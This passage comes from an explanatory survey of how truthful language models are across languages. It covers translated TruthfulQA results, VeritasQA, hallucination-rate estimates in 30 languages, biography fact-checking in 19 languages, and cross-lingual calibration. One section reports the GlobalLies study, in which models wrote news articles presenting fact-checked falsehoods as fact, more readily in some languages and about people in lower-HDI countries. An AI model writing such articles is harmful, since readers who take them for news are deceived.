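| Instruct models, MC2 | 57.7 | 57.5 | 57.1 | 58.2 | 51.7 |
| Base models, judge | 46.3 | 51.7 | 50.0 | 54.1 | 42.1 |
| Base models, MC2 | 45.2 | 47.0 | 45.2 | 48.8 | 49.9 |
| Base models, informative answers | 94.0 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 81.6 | 93.5 |
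| All 12 models, judge | 61.4 | 61.9 | 59.6 | 60.6 | 48.6 |

The last row averages instruct and base models, which show opposite patterns. Among instruct models, the kind people use, truthfulness falls steadily from English to Basque, by 21 points in total. Human markers found a gap of the same size. Among base models, English scores lower than Spanish, Catalan and Galician, which cancels much of the difference in the average. Only Basque stands apart in that row, which seems to support the conclusion of Calvo Figueras and colleagues that the differences between languages are smaller than they expected.

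The gap also varies widely between models. Gemma 2 27B scored 84 percent in English and 73 in Basque, while Llama 3.1 70B scored 79 and 50. Larger models in the same family were usually more truthful, the reverse of the 2021 result, and Calvo Figueras and colleagues suggest that post-training may be part of the reason. But Llama's 70-billion-parameter model lost almost as many points between English and Basque as its 8-billion one.

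### Scoring well by saying little

The base models' high scores outside English come largely from uninformative answers. The study's prompt contains six sample questions with answers, and one of the answers is "I have no comment". Base models often gave that reply in Spanish, Catalan and Galician, but much less in English or Basque. It isn't clear why the languages differ. The reply counts as truthful, although a model that copies it from the prompt is not really abstaining.

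Subtracting the share of uninformative answers from the share of truthful ones gives a rough correction, leaving the answers that were both truthful and informative. This assumes that every uninformative answer counted as truthful. For base models, the result is about 40 percent in English, 33 in Spanish, 35 in Catalan, and 36 in both Galician and Basque, which puts English slightly ahead again.

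The corrected figures also give a rough estimate of what post-training adds, with instruct models scoring higher than base models by about 36 points in English, 39 in Spanish, 34 in Catalan, 31 in Galician and 20 in Basque. The true gains are somewhat smaller, because a few of the instruct models' answers were also uninformative. Most of the benefit in English still seems to carry over to the three Romance languages, but only about half carries over to Basque, which is unrelated to the others. That looks like partial transfer, unless the developers included Spanish or Catalan examples in post-training.

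In Basque, the base models repeated common misconceptions. When asked what happens if you cut an earthworm in half, for example, all of them answered that you get two new earthworms. Some also understood Basque questions poorly, so a low score in Basque reflects both false beliefs and misunderstood questions.

### Where multiple choice goes wrong

Instruct models are equally truthful in English, Spanish, Catalan and Galician when measured by MC2, but human markers and the judge both found a decline. Calvo Figueras and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, to measure how well each automatic score agreed with the human marks. The judge's kappa was between 0.70 and 0.75 in four languages and 0.60 in Basque, about as high as the kappa between two human markers. MC2 agreed with the human marks much less.

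A likely reason is that MC2 only compares prewritten sentences. A model may give the true sentence a slightly higher probability than the false one and still write a wrong answer in Galician that isn't among those sentences. The score also moves towards the middle when a model barely distinguishes between the sentences. This may be why base models got their best MC2 score in Basque, the language they handle worst, while in English they have learned the misconceptions well enough to give them higher probability.

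Neither method captures how a model words its answer. When asked in English who wrote "You cannot find peace by avoiding life", Gemma 2 27B replied that people often credit Virginia Woolf but that there is no definitive proof. In Spanish and Galician it simply named Woolf. In Basque it named the psychologist Abraham Maslow and added an explanation involving his pyramid of needs. Only the English answer conveyed uncertainty. This is one example, but Calvo Figueras and colleagues report that Gemma's English answers were generally longer and better explained.

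*KatotohananQA* (2025), a Filipino translation of TruthfulQA, cites earlier work with another translation, Uhura-TruthfulQA, in which models also made more false claims in African languages with little training text.

### Professional and machine translation

Professional translation is expensive, so Calvo Figueras and colleagues also translated the whole test with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ran the six instruct models on it again. The average scores hardly changed:

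| Translation | Spanish | Catalan | Galician | Basque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional | 72.2 | 69.1 | 67.1 | 55.1 |
| Machine | 71.3 | 69.3 | 67.3 | 56.1 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers conclude that machine translation is enough to extend this test to other languages that have a capable translation model. But the questions are short, with a median of nine words in English, and longer texts may be harder to translate. For MTruthfulQA, the nine-language version in *Selected Languages are All You Need for Cross-lingual Truthfulness Transfer* (2024), native speakers checked GPT-4's translations.

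Although the averages were stable, the judge's verdict changed on about 100 of the 817 questions in each comparison, with about as many changes in one direction as in the other. Often a synonym was enough to turn a true answer into a false one. So when a model gets a particular question right in Spanish and wrong in Catalan, the cause may be the wording rather than the language. Averages over hundreds of questions are much more reliable evidence than individual contradictions.

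### Keeping only universal falsehoods

Many TruthfulQA questions make little sense outside the United States or go out of date. For example, one accepted answer is that Russia belongs to the Council of Europe, which stopped being true in March 2022. *VeritasQA* (Aula-Blasco, Falcão and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses falsehoods that are not tied to any country or recent event. Its 353 questions include 288 kept or adapted from TruthfulQA and 65 new ones, drawn partly from lists of misconceptions in the Arabic, Finnish, German, Indonesian, Spanish and Turkish Wikipedias. All the questions are available in English, Spanish, Catalan and Galician.

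They removed questions about the English language or any one country's laws, politics, economy, superstitions or stereotypes. They also dropped claims without solid scientific evidence either way, such as those about how long a goldfish remembers things, and corrected some answers that had been wrong from the start. Two outside researchers, one Japanese and one South African, then agreed with the reference answers on 94 to 96 percent of the questions they tried.

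The same myth can vary from place to place. One model, when asked in Catalan how many lives a cat has, answered seven, as people in Spain usually do, rather than the nine usual in English.

Aula-Blasco and colleagues tested 15 open models with up to 9 billion parameters and concluded that multilingual models are less truthful in languages with weaker technology support, though their results only partly support this. The table shows three of their measures, averaged over all 15 models. The first is the log probability of the most likely correct answer, where values closer to zero are better. The last is the share of written answers whose word sequences overlap more with a correct reference answer than with a false one.

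| Average over 15 models (calculated) | English | Spanish | Catalan | Galician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability of a correct answer | −7.3 | −7.6 | −10.5 | −13.6 |
| MC2 (%) | 48.5 | 54.6 | 52.5 | 51.2 |
| Written answers closer to a correct reference (%) | 36.2 | 37.7 | 36.9 | 34.1 |

Only the log probability falls sharply, and it depends heavily on how well a model writes the language. A model that assigns low probability to Galician sentences in general does so whether they are true or false, and sentences that the tokenizer splits into more pieces tend to score even lower. On MC2, all 15 models did better in Spanish than in English. Many models also answered Galician questions in another Romance language, so word overlap with a Galician reference is a poor measure of whether those answers were true. Aula-Blasco and colleagues acknowledge that their scores may reflect proficiency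 in a language more than truthfulness.

Restricting the test to universal falsehoods makes it fairer across languages, but also easier. When Calvo Figueras and colleagues split TruthfulQA the same way, all the instruct models did substantially better on the 288 universal questions than on the other 529, and some came close to 90 percent. They argue that a test without local and changing topics will soon stop distinguishing between models. Such a test also leaves out much of what people ask about, such as local laws or rumours about their own government. TruthfulQA's local questions are about the United States, so neither test shows whether a model repeats Galician falsehoods in Galician.

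### Writing false articles on request

*To Lie or Not to Lie?* (Khan, Dogan and colleagues, 2026) presents GlobalLies, a dataset about local falsehoods. The researchers collected claims that fact-checkers had found false in 2025 in the United States, Turkey, Pakistan, Nigeria, Nepal, Iran, Cameroon and Arab countries. They then wrote 440 requests for an article presenting one of these claims as fact, each in Arabic, English, Farsi, French, Igbo, Nepali, Turkish and Urdu. Native speakers recorded whether a model wrote the article or refused.

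In this first experiment, the models complied least often in English. For claims about Nigeria, Llama 3.3 70B wrote the article 69 percent of the time in English, 88 percent in Urdu and 100 percent in Nepali. For claims about Cameroon, GPT-4o did so 77 percent of the time in English, 93 percent in French and 100 percent in Urdu. The exception was Igbo, in which GPT-4o complied less often than in other languages despite the small amount of Igbo text available. Khan and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may refuse more often when it understands a request poorly. Both models were also more cautious about claims about the United States.

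To cover the rest of the world, the researchers replaced the country, person or organisation in each claim with names from 195 countries. Llama 3.3 70B answered nearly 670,000 of these requests, and the same model then judged whether it had complied. Where humans also judged the responses, the model's verdicts matched theirs about 90 percent of the time, though less often in Igbo.

In English, compliance ranged from about 65 percent for claims about Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States to 83 percent for claims about Eswatini. Khan and colleagues compared these rates with the Human Development Index (HDI), a United Nations measure that combines health, education and income. They used the HDI as a stand-in for how well the web covers a country. A negative correlation means the model complied more often for countries with a lower HDI.

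| Language | Claims about a country (% written) | Claims about a public figure (% written) | Correlation with HDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 77 | 41 | −0.35 |
| French | 70 | 37 | −0.42 |
| Arabic | 80 | 69 | −0.20 |
| Turkish | 90 | 83 | −0.28 |
| Igbo | 76 | 62 | −0.15 |
| Nepali | 81 | 76 | −0.10 (not significant) |
| Urdu | 74 | 68 | −0.05 (not significant) |
| Farsi | 62 | 58 | 0.01 (not significant) |

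The link with HDI is modest. In English it accounts for about an eighth of the variation between countries, and in three of the eight languages there is no reliable link. The paper's abstract reports much higher rates in many lower-resource languages, but in this larger experiment Llama wrote false articles about countries less often in Igbo, Urdu and Farsi than in English. Khan and colleagues also found no significant relation between a language's rate and its share of mC4, a large multilingual training set. Errors by the automatic judge may explain part of the disagreement between the two experiments. The Farsi data may also contain a fault, since rates for individual countries range from 0 to 89 percent.

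The clearest difference between languages was in false claims about named public figures. Llama refused to write most of these claims in English and French, but wrote more than half of them in the other six languages. Its tendency to refuse false stories about individuals thus appears almost as strong in French as in English, but much weaker in Turkish or Nepali.

Khan and colleagues also tried two kinds of safeguard. Classifiers that screen requests for harmful content missed most of the false claims overall, and the share they caught varied by language. Checking each claim against web pages before writing reduced the number of false articles by up to 53 percent, but it also blocked many articles on true claims, because the system tended to reject whatever it could not confirm. This check worked best where the web covered the country well in the language of the search.

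### Belief and compliance

On TruthfulQA, the best models are moderately less truthful in Basque than in English, while in GlobalLies one model's compliance rises from 69 percent to 100 percent when the language changes. These findings are compatible because TruthfulQA tests whether a model answers questions truthfully, while GlobalLies tests whether it will write something false on request. A model could know that a claim is false and still write the article, just as it would write a short story. Under the definition of honesty used here, it is doubtful whether such an article counts as the model's own statement, although readers who take it for news would be deceived.

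Compliance in GlobalLies also depends on whether a model can recognise a false claim, not only on its willingness to repeat one. When Khan and colleagues requested articles on 400 true claims, Llama wrote nearly all of them, so its refusals of false claims must have reflected some ability to distinguish suspect claims, not just a general reluctance to write news. But the false claims circulated in 2025, after the first release of both GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, and many of the versions with swapped countries had never circulated anywhere, so the models' training data could seldom have included a correction. The models may have been better at recognising an implausible story about Britain than one about Eswatini because their training data contained more about Britain.

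The falsehoods also differ in type. Myths about earthworms or knuckles have been corrected in many languages, and a model may carry the correction over from English. A rumour about a Nepali politician may have been corrected only in Nepali, if at all. Local falsehoods could therefore produce larger gaps between languages than universal ones, even when the task is the same. To separate the effect of the task from that of the falsehood, researchers could turn the GlobalLies claims into plain questions, such as whether the politician really made the remark, and ask the same models in the same eight languages. If a model answers correctly in Nepali but still writes the false article, the problem is its failure to refuse. If it answers wrongly, training it to refuse false requests would help little, because it could not tell which requests were false.

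## Counting made-up statements in thirty languages

Models also make false statements that nobody has written before. A model asked about a small-town church may invent an architect and then describe the tower correctly. Marking the whole answer true or false, as TruthfulQA does, doesn't show how much of it the model made up. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (Ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) instead estimates the share of hallucinated text in long answers from 11 open models in 30 languages. The study found no link between that share and how much text a language has online. Two other studies, using different methods, found more hallucination in languages with less text.

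### Training the detector

Each model answered about 51,000 questions, too many for people to check, so the researchers trained a detector. They started from FAVA, an English dataset of about 30,000 passages into which a language model had inserted six types of error. Four types are false: a wrong name, a wrong relation, a contradiction of known facts, or something that doesn't exist. The other two are opinions and statements that the reference text can neither confirm nor refute, so a detector trained on FAVA learns to flag some statements that may be true. The researchers translated the passages into all 30 languages with NLLB, an open translation model, and labelled each token as part of an inserted error or not.

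The detector is a modified Llama 3 8B. Given a Wikipedia text followed by a model's answer, it labels each token of the answer as hallucinated or not. Ul Islam and colleagues trained one detector on all 30 languages and a separate one for each language. The shared detector did better in all five languages where they had human labels to check against. In Arabic, for example, its F1 score was 61.6 out of 100, compared with 54.4 for the Arabic-only detector. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged tokens that are hallucinated) with recall (the share of hallucinated tokens that the detector flags). Training on other languages improved detection in Arabic, a small case of cross-lingual transfer.

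### From flagged tokens to a rate

The detector makes many mistakes, so the researchers corrected for them. If it flags $H$ of the $N$ tokens that a model wrote in some language, and its precision and recall in that language are $P$ and $R$, the estimated hallucination rate is

$$\text{rate} = \frac{P \cdot H}{R \cdot N} \times 100\%$$

Suppose the detector flags 90 of 1,000 tokens. If its precision is 80 percent, 72 of the 90 are hallucinated. If its recall is 60 percent, those 72 are 60 percent of all the hallucinated tokens, so the total is 120 and the estimated rate is 12 percent.

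To measure precision and recall, the researchers had GPT-4 answer 300 questions in each language, then insert errors into its own answers and mark each error. These labels cost about $77 per language. Human labels cost far more, so the researchers collected them for only five languages. In those languages, people marked the same passages without seeing GPT-4's labels. The last two rows of the table show $P/R$, the factor by which the formula multiplies the share of flagged tokens.

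| | German | Russian | Turkish | Arabic | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's F1, machine-made labels | 89.5 | 89.1 | 86.4 | 82.5 | 69.7 |
| Detector's F1, human labels | 65.0 | 65.5 | 72.5 | 61.6 | 58.7 |
| Correction factor, machine-made labels (calculated) | 1.04 | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.25 | 1.21 |
| Correction factor, human labels (calculated) | 0.79 | 0.92 | 1.19 | 1.39 | 1.31 |

The detector looks much worse against human labels, but Ul Islam and colleagues point out that the rate depends only on the ratio of precision to recall. They calculated rates for three models in the five languages with both sets of labels, and the two sets of rates correlated at 0.83. They conclude that machine-made labels are good enough for the other 25 languages.

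The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. Both rates in each pair use the same flagged tokens and the same total, so they would tend to rise and fall together even if the machine-made labels were poor. The choice of labels can also change which language looks worse. One model's rate was higher in German than in Arabic with machine-made labels (11.5 versus 9.2 percent), but lower with human labels (8.7 versus 10.2 percent). The human labels were not fully independent of GPT-4, because the researchers hired only people whose marks agreed with GPT-4's at least 40 percent of the time in a trial. All five languages have plenty of text, so the check provides little evidence about Sindhi or Basque.

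### Rates from Sindhi to Hebrew

For the main test, GPT-4 wrote 51,133 questions about 25,685 Wikipedia articles, using each language's own edition for its questions. The models, which had about 2 to 9 billion parameters, gave long answers. Averaged over languages, their hallucination rates ranged from 7 to 12 percent of tokens, and the two Gemma 2 models had the lowest rates.

Sindhi had the lowest rate, 5.8 percent, although its Wikipedia has only about 18,000 articles. Hebrew had the highest, 16.8 percent. Across the 30 languages, the rate did not correlate with a language's share of Common Crawl or with the number of articles in its Wikipedia. With 30 languages, a correlation has to exceed about 0.36 to be statistically significant, so a weak relation could have been missed, but a strong one should have shown up.

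If models really make up statements equally often in Sindhi and French, behaviour learned in one language may carry over to others. A less encouraging possibility is that training has not reduced made-up statements much in either language. English would have been a useful comparison because it has the most honesty training, but it is not among the 30 languages.

Models that officially support more languages had higher hallucination rates, with a correlation of 0.88. The reported p-value of 0.049 implies only five data points, and the models also differ in developer, training data and size. The correlation is therefore not good evidence that adding languages causes hallucination.

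### Tokens, statements and answers

The models wrote longer answers in languages they handled better, and these contained more hallucinated tokens in total. But a longer answer can have more hallucinated tokens and still have a lower hallucination rate. For example, if a French answer has 30 invented tokens out of 300 and a Sindhi answer has 9 out of 60, the French answer contains more false information, but readers have more reason to doubt any given part of the Sindhi answer because its rate is 15 percent rather than 10.

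Another common measure, the share of answers with at least one hallucination, also rises with answer length. If each statement had an independent 10 percent chance of being invented, 41 percent of answers with five statements would contain at least one invented statement, and 88 percent of answers with twenty would. A model could therefore look worse in English than in Swahili just because its English answers are longer.

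As on TruthfulQA, a model can do well on all these measures by writing little or by often replying that it doesn't know (see the section on abstention). Ul Islam and colleagues manually checked 60 German and Arabic answers from Cohere's Aya 23 8B and found that 5 percent were "I don't know" replies and 10 percent repeated words or sentences.

### Biographies in 19 languages

FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced for English in 2023, counts statements instead of tokens. A language model splits an answer into short statements with one piece of information each, such as "she was born in 1950". A model then checks each statement against a reference text, usually Wikipedia. For an answer with a set of statements $A$ and a reference $C$, the score is

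$$\text{FActScore} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 for a supported statement and 0 otherwise. A higher score means less hallucination.

Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024), in *Multilingual hallucination gaps*, asked six open models for biographies in 19 languages of 485 well-known people, all of whom had a Wikipedia article in each language. They dropped answers in the wrong language and checked the rest with Mistral 7B, a small open model. In one version, they translated the biographies into English and checked them against the English Wikipedia. In another, they checked each one against the Wikipedia in its own language.

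| Supported statements (%) | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource | Low-resource, own-language Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 23 8B | 70.2 | 68.3 | 55.0 | 28.4 | 41.7 |
| Aya 23 35B | 75.1 | 74.4 | 63.2 | 28.3 | 38.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 70.5 | 63.7 | 58.4 | 54.3 | 46.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 66.7 | 68.6 | 68.1 | 67.4 | 49.8 |
| Qwen2 7B | 73.0 | 65.6 | 52.8 | 37.8 | 42.2 |
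| Qwen2 72B | 73.5 | 74.7 | 72.3 | 57.4 | 48.7 |
| All six models | 71.8 | 69.3 | 61.3 | 47.6 | 44.4 |

The first four columns use the English Wikipedia. On average, the score drops by 24 points from English to the low-resource languages (Bengali, Malay, Tamil, Swahili and Javanese), and the number of statements per biography falls from 82 to 34. The size of the score drop varies widely between models. Llama 3 70B shows no gap, while both Aya models lose more than 40 points. None of the five low-resource languages is on Aya's list of supported languages.

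Languages with more available text do not always score higher, even when all share the same reference. In *Multi-FAct*, an earlier study, Shafayat, Kim and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write biographies of national leaders in nine languages and checked translations against the English Wikipedia. English and Swahili both scored 62 percent, Bengali 58, and Chinese and Korean only 49. The English biographies still contained the most correct statements because they were longer.

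### Answers from a supplied text

The clearest gap comes from a test that doesn't require the model to recall facts. Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, gave five models Wikipedia passages with questions whose answers appear word for word in the passage. They counted any part of a model's answer that the passage did not support as a hallucination. The dataset, MultiWikiQHalluA, covers 215 languages, but they published results only for English, German, Danish and Icelandic.

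Each language has its own small detector, trained on 4,000 questions, each paired with its correct answer and a version of that answer altered by GPT-5 mini. The table shows the share of tokens that the detector flagged, followed by the share of answers with at least one flagged token.

| Flagged tokens / answers (%) | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 3 / 7 | 9 / 17 | 17 / 52 | 36 / 60 |
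| Qwen3 14B | 1 / 2 | 3 / 4 | 8 / 12 | 17 / 26 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2 / 3 | 5 / 6 | 8 / 13 | 20 / 27 |
| Cogito 32B | 1 / 1 | 5 / 6 | 7 / 9 | 18 / 18 |
| Cogito 70B | 2 / 3 | 5 / 6 | 7 / 8 | 15 / 19 |

Every model did worst in Icelandic and best in English. Larger models did better in Icelandic than Qwen3 0.6B, but the detector still flagged at least 15 percent of their tokens. For Cogito 32B, it flagged 18 percent of tokens and 18 percent of answers, so it must have flagged nearly every token in those answers, unless they were much longer than the rest. This would happen if the model gave only a wrong name or date as its answer, or if the detector flagged whole Icelandic answers that it could not interpret.

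### Why the results disagree

Model size can't explain why Ul Islam and colleagues found no gap. They tested only small models, and in the biography study the smaller Llama and Qwen models had larger gaps than the bigger ones. By that pattern, Ul Islam and colleagues should have found a large gap. Both studies also included the same small model, Aya 23 8B.

Answer length affects counts but does not explain the gap in rates. Ul Islam and colleagues found almost no correlation between answer length and hallucination rate across languages (−0.05). In the biography study, low-resource answers were shorter and still had a larger share of unsupported statements. Chataigner and colleagues lowered the score of biographies with ten or fewer statements. This probably added to the gap for models that wrote very little, but the average low-resource biography had 34 statements.

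Thoresen and Smart suggest that tokenization could inflate token rates in Icelandic, because one Icelandic word may become several tokens. Splitting words into more tokens increases both the number of invented tokens and the total, so it raises the rate only if invented words split more than others. Suppose a ten-word answer contains one invented name. If every word is one token, the rate is 10 percent. If the name alone becomes four tokens, the rate is 4 out of 13, or 31 percent. This could explain part of the Icelandic rate but not the large share of flagged answers, since each answer counts only once, however many of its tokens are invented.

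The reference text strongly affects the score. Suppose 80 percent of the statements in a biography are true. If the English article covers 90 percent of those true statements, the score is $0.8 \times 0.9$, or 72 percent. If a short Swahili article covers 40 percent of them, the same biography scores 32 percent. Shafayat and colleagues found that the scoring error grew steadily as the reference article got shorter. For the 100 longest Swahili biographies whose subjects also had an English article, the Swahili articles averaged 866 words in English translation, while the English articles averaged 5,003. Combining several European Wikipedias brought the error close to zero, so missing coverage seems to be the main problem.

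This may be why Llama 3 70B scores 67 percent in low-resource languages with the English Wikipedia as reference, but 50 percent with the local ones. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reference, because with the local Wikipedias Mistral also had to process languages it handles less well, and it often translated the statements into English without being told to. Both Aya models and Qwen2 7B, however, scored higher in low-resource languages with the local Wikipedias.

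Thin references can't account for the whole gap, because 24 points remain when every biography is checked against the English Wikipedia. Translation is unlikely to cause the rest. When Shafayat and colleagues translated English biographies into eight languages and scored them with their method, which translates them back, the average error stayed within 4 points. Thin references also can't easily explain the Icelandic results, because each passage contained the answer. Ul Islam and colleagues found no gap even though they used only the opening summary of each article, and thin summaries in low-resource languages would have raised the rates there. They may have limited this effect by choosing only articles with at least 2,000 characters and enough collaborative editing.

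**Detector error** is harder to rule out, and it could have hidden a gap in one study and created one in another. In Hebrew, Ul Islam and colleagues' detector found only 33 percent of the errors GPT-4 had inserted, so the formula multiplies the flagged share by about 2.5, compared with about 1.2 in Sindhi. Before correction, the detector flagged about 6.7 percent of tokens in Hebrew and 4.9 percent in Sindhi, so most of the difference between the highest and lowest rates comes from the correction. If the detector misses a larger share of natural errors than of inserted ones in Sindhi, the true Sindhi rate is higher than 5.8 percent.

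The formula may also shrink differences between languages. It assumes that precision is the same on the test passages as on real answers, but precision depends on how common errors are. The test passages are dense with them, with roughly four marked errors each in the five languages with human labels. Consider a detector that catches 80 percent of hallucinated tokens and wrongly flags 3 percent of the others:

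| Share of tokens hallucinated | Flagged | Precision | Estimate using the test set's precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (test set) | 26.1% | 92% | 30% |
| 15% | 14.6% | 82% | 16.7% |
| 5% | 6.9% | 58% | 7.9% |

A language with three times the hallucination rate of another would appear to have only about twice the rate. These numbers are invented, but any detector that sometimes flags correct text would cause this kind of distortion.

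The Icelandic test, by contrast, probably overstates the hallucination rate. Thoresen and Smart report flagged tokens without correcting for the detector's mistakes, and they acknowledge that it may raise more false alarms in low-resource languages. They published F1 scores for Danish and German but none for Icelandic. If the Icelandic detector wrongly flagged one correct token in ten, a model that made nothing up would still show a rate of 10 percent. Other work gives little reason to trust such detectors without checking them. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (2025) tested several in 14 languages, and in every language the flagged passages overlapped poorly with the real hallucinations. As recently as January 2026, *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) reported no known earlier comparison of detectors between high- and low-resource languages on factual questions.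 The section on internal signals of truth covers detectors that read a model's internal activations instead of a reference text.

The studies also cover different languages and questions. Ul Islam and colleagues left out Amharic, Aymara, Hausa and Tamil because GPT-4 wrote them too badly to produce test passages. Malay is the only one of the biography study's five low-resource languages that Ul Islam and colleagues included among their 30, and Chataigner and colleagues had to discard most of their Malay answers because they were in the wrong language. Ul Islam and colleagues may therefore have excluded the languages where models invent most. Their questions also differ by language because each set comes from that language's Wikipedia, so the Sindhi questions may be easier.

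The two studies share several medium-resource languages, including Korean, Turkish and Vietnamese. The biography scores for that group were about 10 points below English, so the choice of languages can't be the whole explanation. The reported gap is largest for Icelandic, where people could check a few hundred answers by hand to see how many of the flagged ones are wrong.

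## Stated confidence and stated reasoning in different languages

Few people can check a model's answers against a reference text, so many go by how sure the model sounds and what reasons it gives. Suppose a model is right 80 percent of the time when it writes "I'm certain" in English, but only 60 percent of the time when it writes the equivalent in Thai. Thai readers then have a less reliable guide to which answers to trust.

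### Two sources of a confidence figure

Researchers can calculate a model's confidence from its token probabilities. On a multiple-choice question, they usually take the probability that the model gives to the option it picks. For a longer answer $y$ to a question $x$, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MLINGCONF*, took the geometric mean over its $N$ tokens:

$$\text{Conf}(x, y) = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x)\right)^{1/N}$$

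An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 gets a confidence of $\sqrt{0.36}$, or 60 percent. Without the root, long answers would look uncertain just because their confidence would be a product of more probabilities.

The other source is the model's own words, either a number ("80 percent sure") or a phrase ("I think"). Researchers call this verbalized confidence, and any user can ask for it. A method called P(True) combines the two sources by asking the model whether its answer is true and measuring the probability of the reply "true".

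The two sources can disagree even when the model is honest. A model that represents Ottawa as the capital of Canada may split its probability between "Ottawa" and "The capital is Ottawa", so its token probabilities partly reflect its choice of wording.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far confidence is from accuracy. Researchers sort $n$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, usually ten, and compare the average confidence in each bin $B_m$ with the share of correct answers there:

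$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here is an example with 100 answers in two bins:

| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Correct | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 60 | 90% | 48 (80%) | 10 points | 6 |
| Low confidence | 40 | 45% | 24 (60%) | 15 points | 6 |

The ECE is 12 percent. Over all 100 answers, average confidence and accuracy are both 72 percent, so comparing only the averages would miss the error.

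Confidence figures can have a low ECE without being useful. A model that is right 60 percent of the time and always states 60 percent has an ECE of zero, but its users can't tell which answers to doubt. Many studies therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 50 percent is no better than chance.

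### Early comparisons

Yang, Dan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs*, trained five older models on English questions about supplied passages and tested them on parallel questions in 12 languages. The average expected calibration error was 7 percent in English and 18 percent in the other languages.

The gap was fairly easy to shrink. Temperature scaling divides a model's scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities, which changes its confidence but not its answers. For BERT Multilingual, a constant fitted only on English questions cut the average ECE across the 12 languages from 16.4 to 6.3 percent. Adding 1,000 examples in five other languages to an English training set almost 100 times larger cut the average ECE to 5.9 percent and made the model slightly more accurate. Yang and colleagues conclude that a small set of cheaply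 translated samples is enough to improve calibration. Since the English constant worked almost as well, the model's confidence was probably off in the same direction in most languages.

Xue and colleagues tested chat models on trivia, arithmetic, common-sense and science questions in five languages. Averaged over token probabilities, P(True) and verbalized confidence, GPT-3.5's expected calibration error (ECE) was 23 percent in English, about 30 percent in French, Chinese and Japanese, and 41 percent in Thai. Llama 3.1 8B's was 23 percent in English and French and about 34 percent in Chinese, Japanese and Thai. GPT-3.5 had a lower ECE for verbalized confidence (about 28 percent) than for token probabilities (about 35 percent), but Llama had a lower ECE for token probabilities.

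English also lost its advantage on questions about a single country's culture, history or geography, where Xue and colleagues found that accuracy and confidence estimates were best in that country's language.

### Calibration in 15 and in 122 languages

*Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on two human-translated, multiple-choice tests. MMMLU has exam questions from many subjects in 15 languages, and Belebele has reading questions in 122. The table shows results on MMMLU, with confidence taken from token probabilities.

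| Model | ECE, English (%) | ECE, other languages (%) | AUROC, English (%) | AUROC, other languages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 4.6 | 23.1 | 80.4 | 64.1 |
| DeepSeek | 9.1 | 26.2 | 66.2 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3 | 12.1 | 13.7 | 82.3 | 73.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 15.8 | 21.2 | 78.2 | 70.2 |
| Phi | 20.5 | 27.1 | 71.1 | 57.4 |
| Aya | 20.7 | 26.8 | 74.7 | 68.3 |
| Mistral | 23.9 | 34.2 | 73.8 | 63.7 |
| Olmo 3 | 28.7 | 27.2 | 64.7 | 56.4 |

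Seven of the eight models were better calibrated in English, and all eight separated right answers from wrong ones better in English. Qwen3, whose pretraining text covers 119 languages, had a much smaller gap in expected calibration error between English and other languages than Qwen2.5, whose text covers 29. LLaMA3 was well calibrated in English and mostly underconfident in other languages, while Aya was overconfident in every language.

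Zhou and colleagues conclude that calibration is better in languages with more text, but the evidence is mixed. On Belebele, a language's share of Common Crawl correlated with LLaMA3's AUROC (0.66) and Brier score (−0.59). The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better. Both measures reflect how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so they don't isolate calibration.

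On MMMLU, LLaMA3's average ECE was 22 percent in high-resource languages, including English, and 23 percent in low-resource ones. The high-resource average rises to 24 percent without English, but falls to 21 percent if Chinese is also excluded. LLaMA3 got only 23 percent of the Chinese questions right, less than guessing among four options would give, which suggests a fault in the test format. The difference is clearer for Aya, whose average ECE was 25 percent in high-resource languages other than English and 30 percent in low-resource ones.

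A model can also have a low ECE when it is only guessing. If it guesses among four options and gives each a probability of about 25 percent, it is well calibrated, because it will be right about 25 percent of the time. LLaMA3's ECE in Yoruba was only 8 percent, although it got just 27 percent of the questions right.

The gap also appears outside multiple choice. When LLaMA3 answered open factual questions and rated its confidence on a scale from 1 to 9, its ECE was 27 percent in English and 41 percent in other languages. On school maths problems, the figures were 13 and 24 percent. When confidence was measured with P(True) instead, the gap on maths problems nearly disappeared (11 and 13 percent).

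### Confidence from an earlier layer

Zhou and colleagues also calculated confidence at intermediate layers, using the same technique as the logit lens in the section on factual recall. At each layer $\ell$, they took the probability of the answer $\hat{y}$ that the model finally gave:

$$\text{Conf}_\ell = \big[\text{softmax}(W h_\ell)\big]_{\hat{y}}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$, and $W$ is the matrix that normally turns the final activation into a score for each token. In English, calibration improved layer by layer through to the last. In many other languages, it was best from about layer 24 of 32 in LLaMA3 and layer 26 in Aya, then got worse before the final layer.

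Zhou and colleagues suggest that the late-intermediate layers represent meaning in a form that languages share, so a confidence signal there works for all of them. The final layer turns that representation into output, and mostly English post-training has fitted its probabilities to English. That would explain LLaMA3's large gap, but it explains Aya less well, because Aya shows the same pattern even though its developers post-trained it in many languages.

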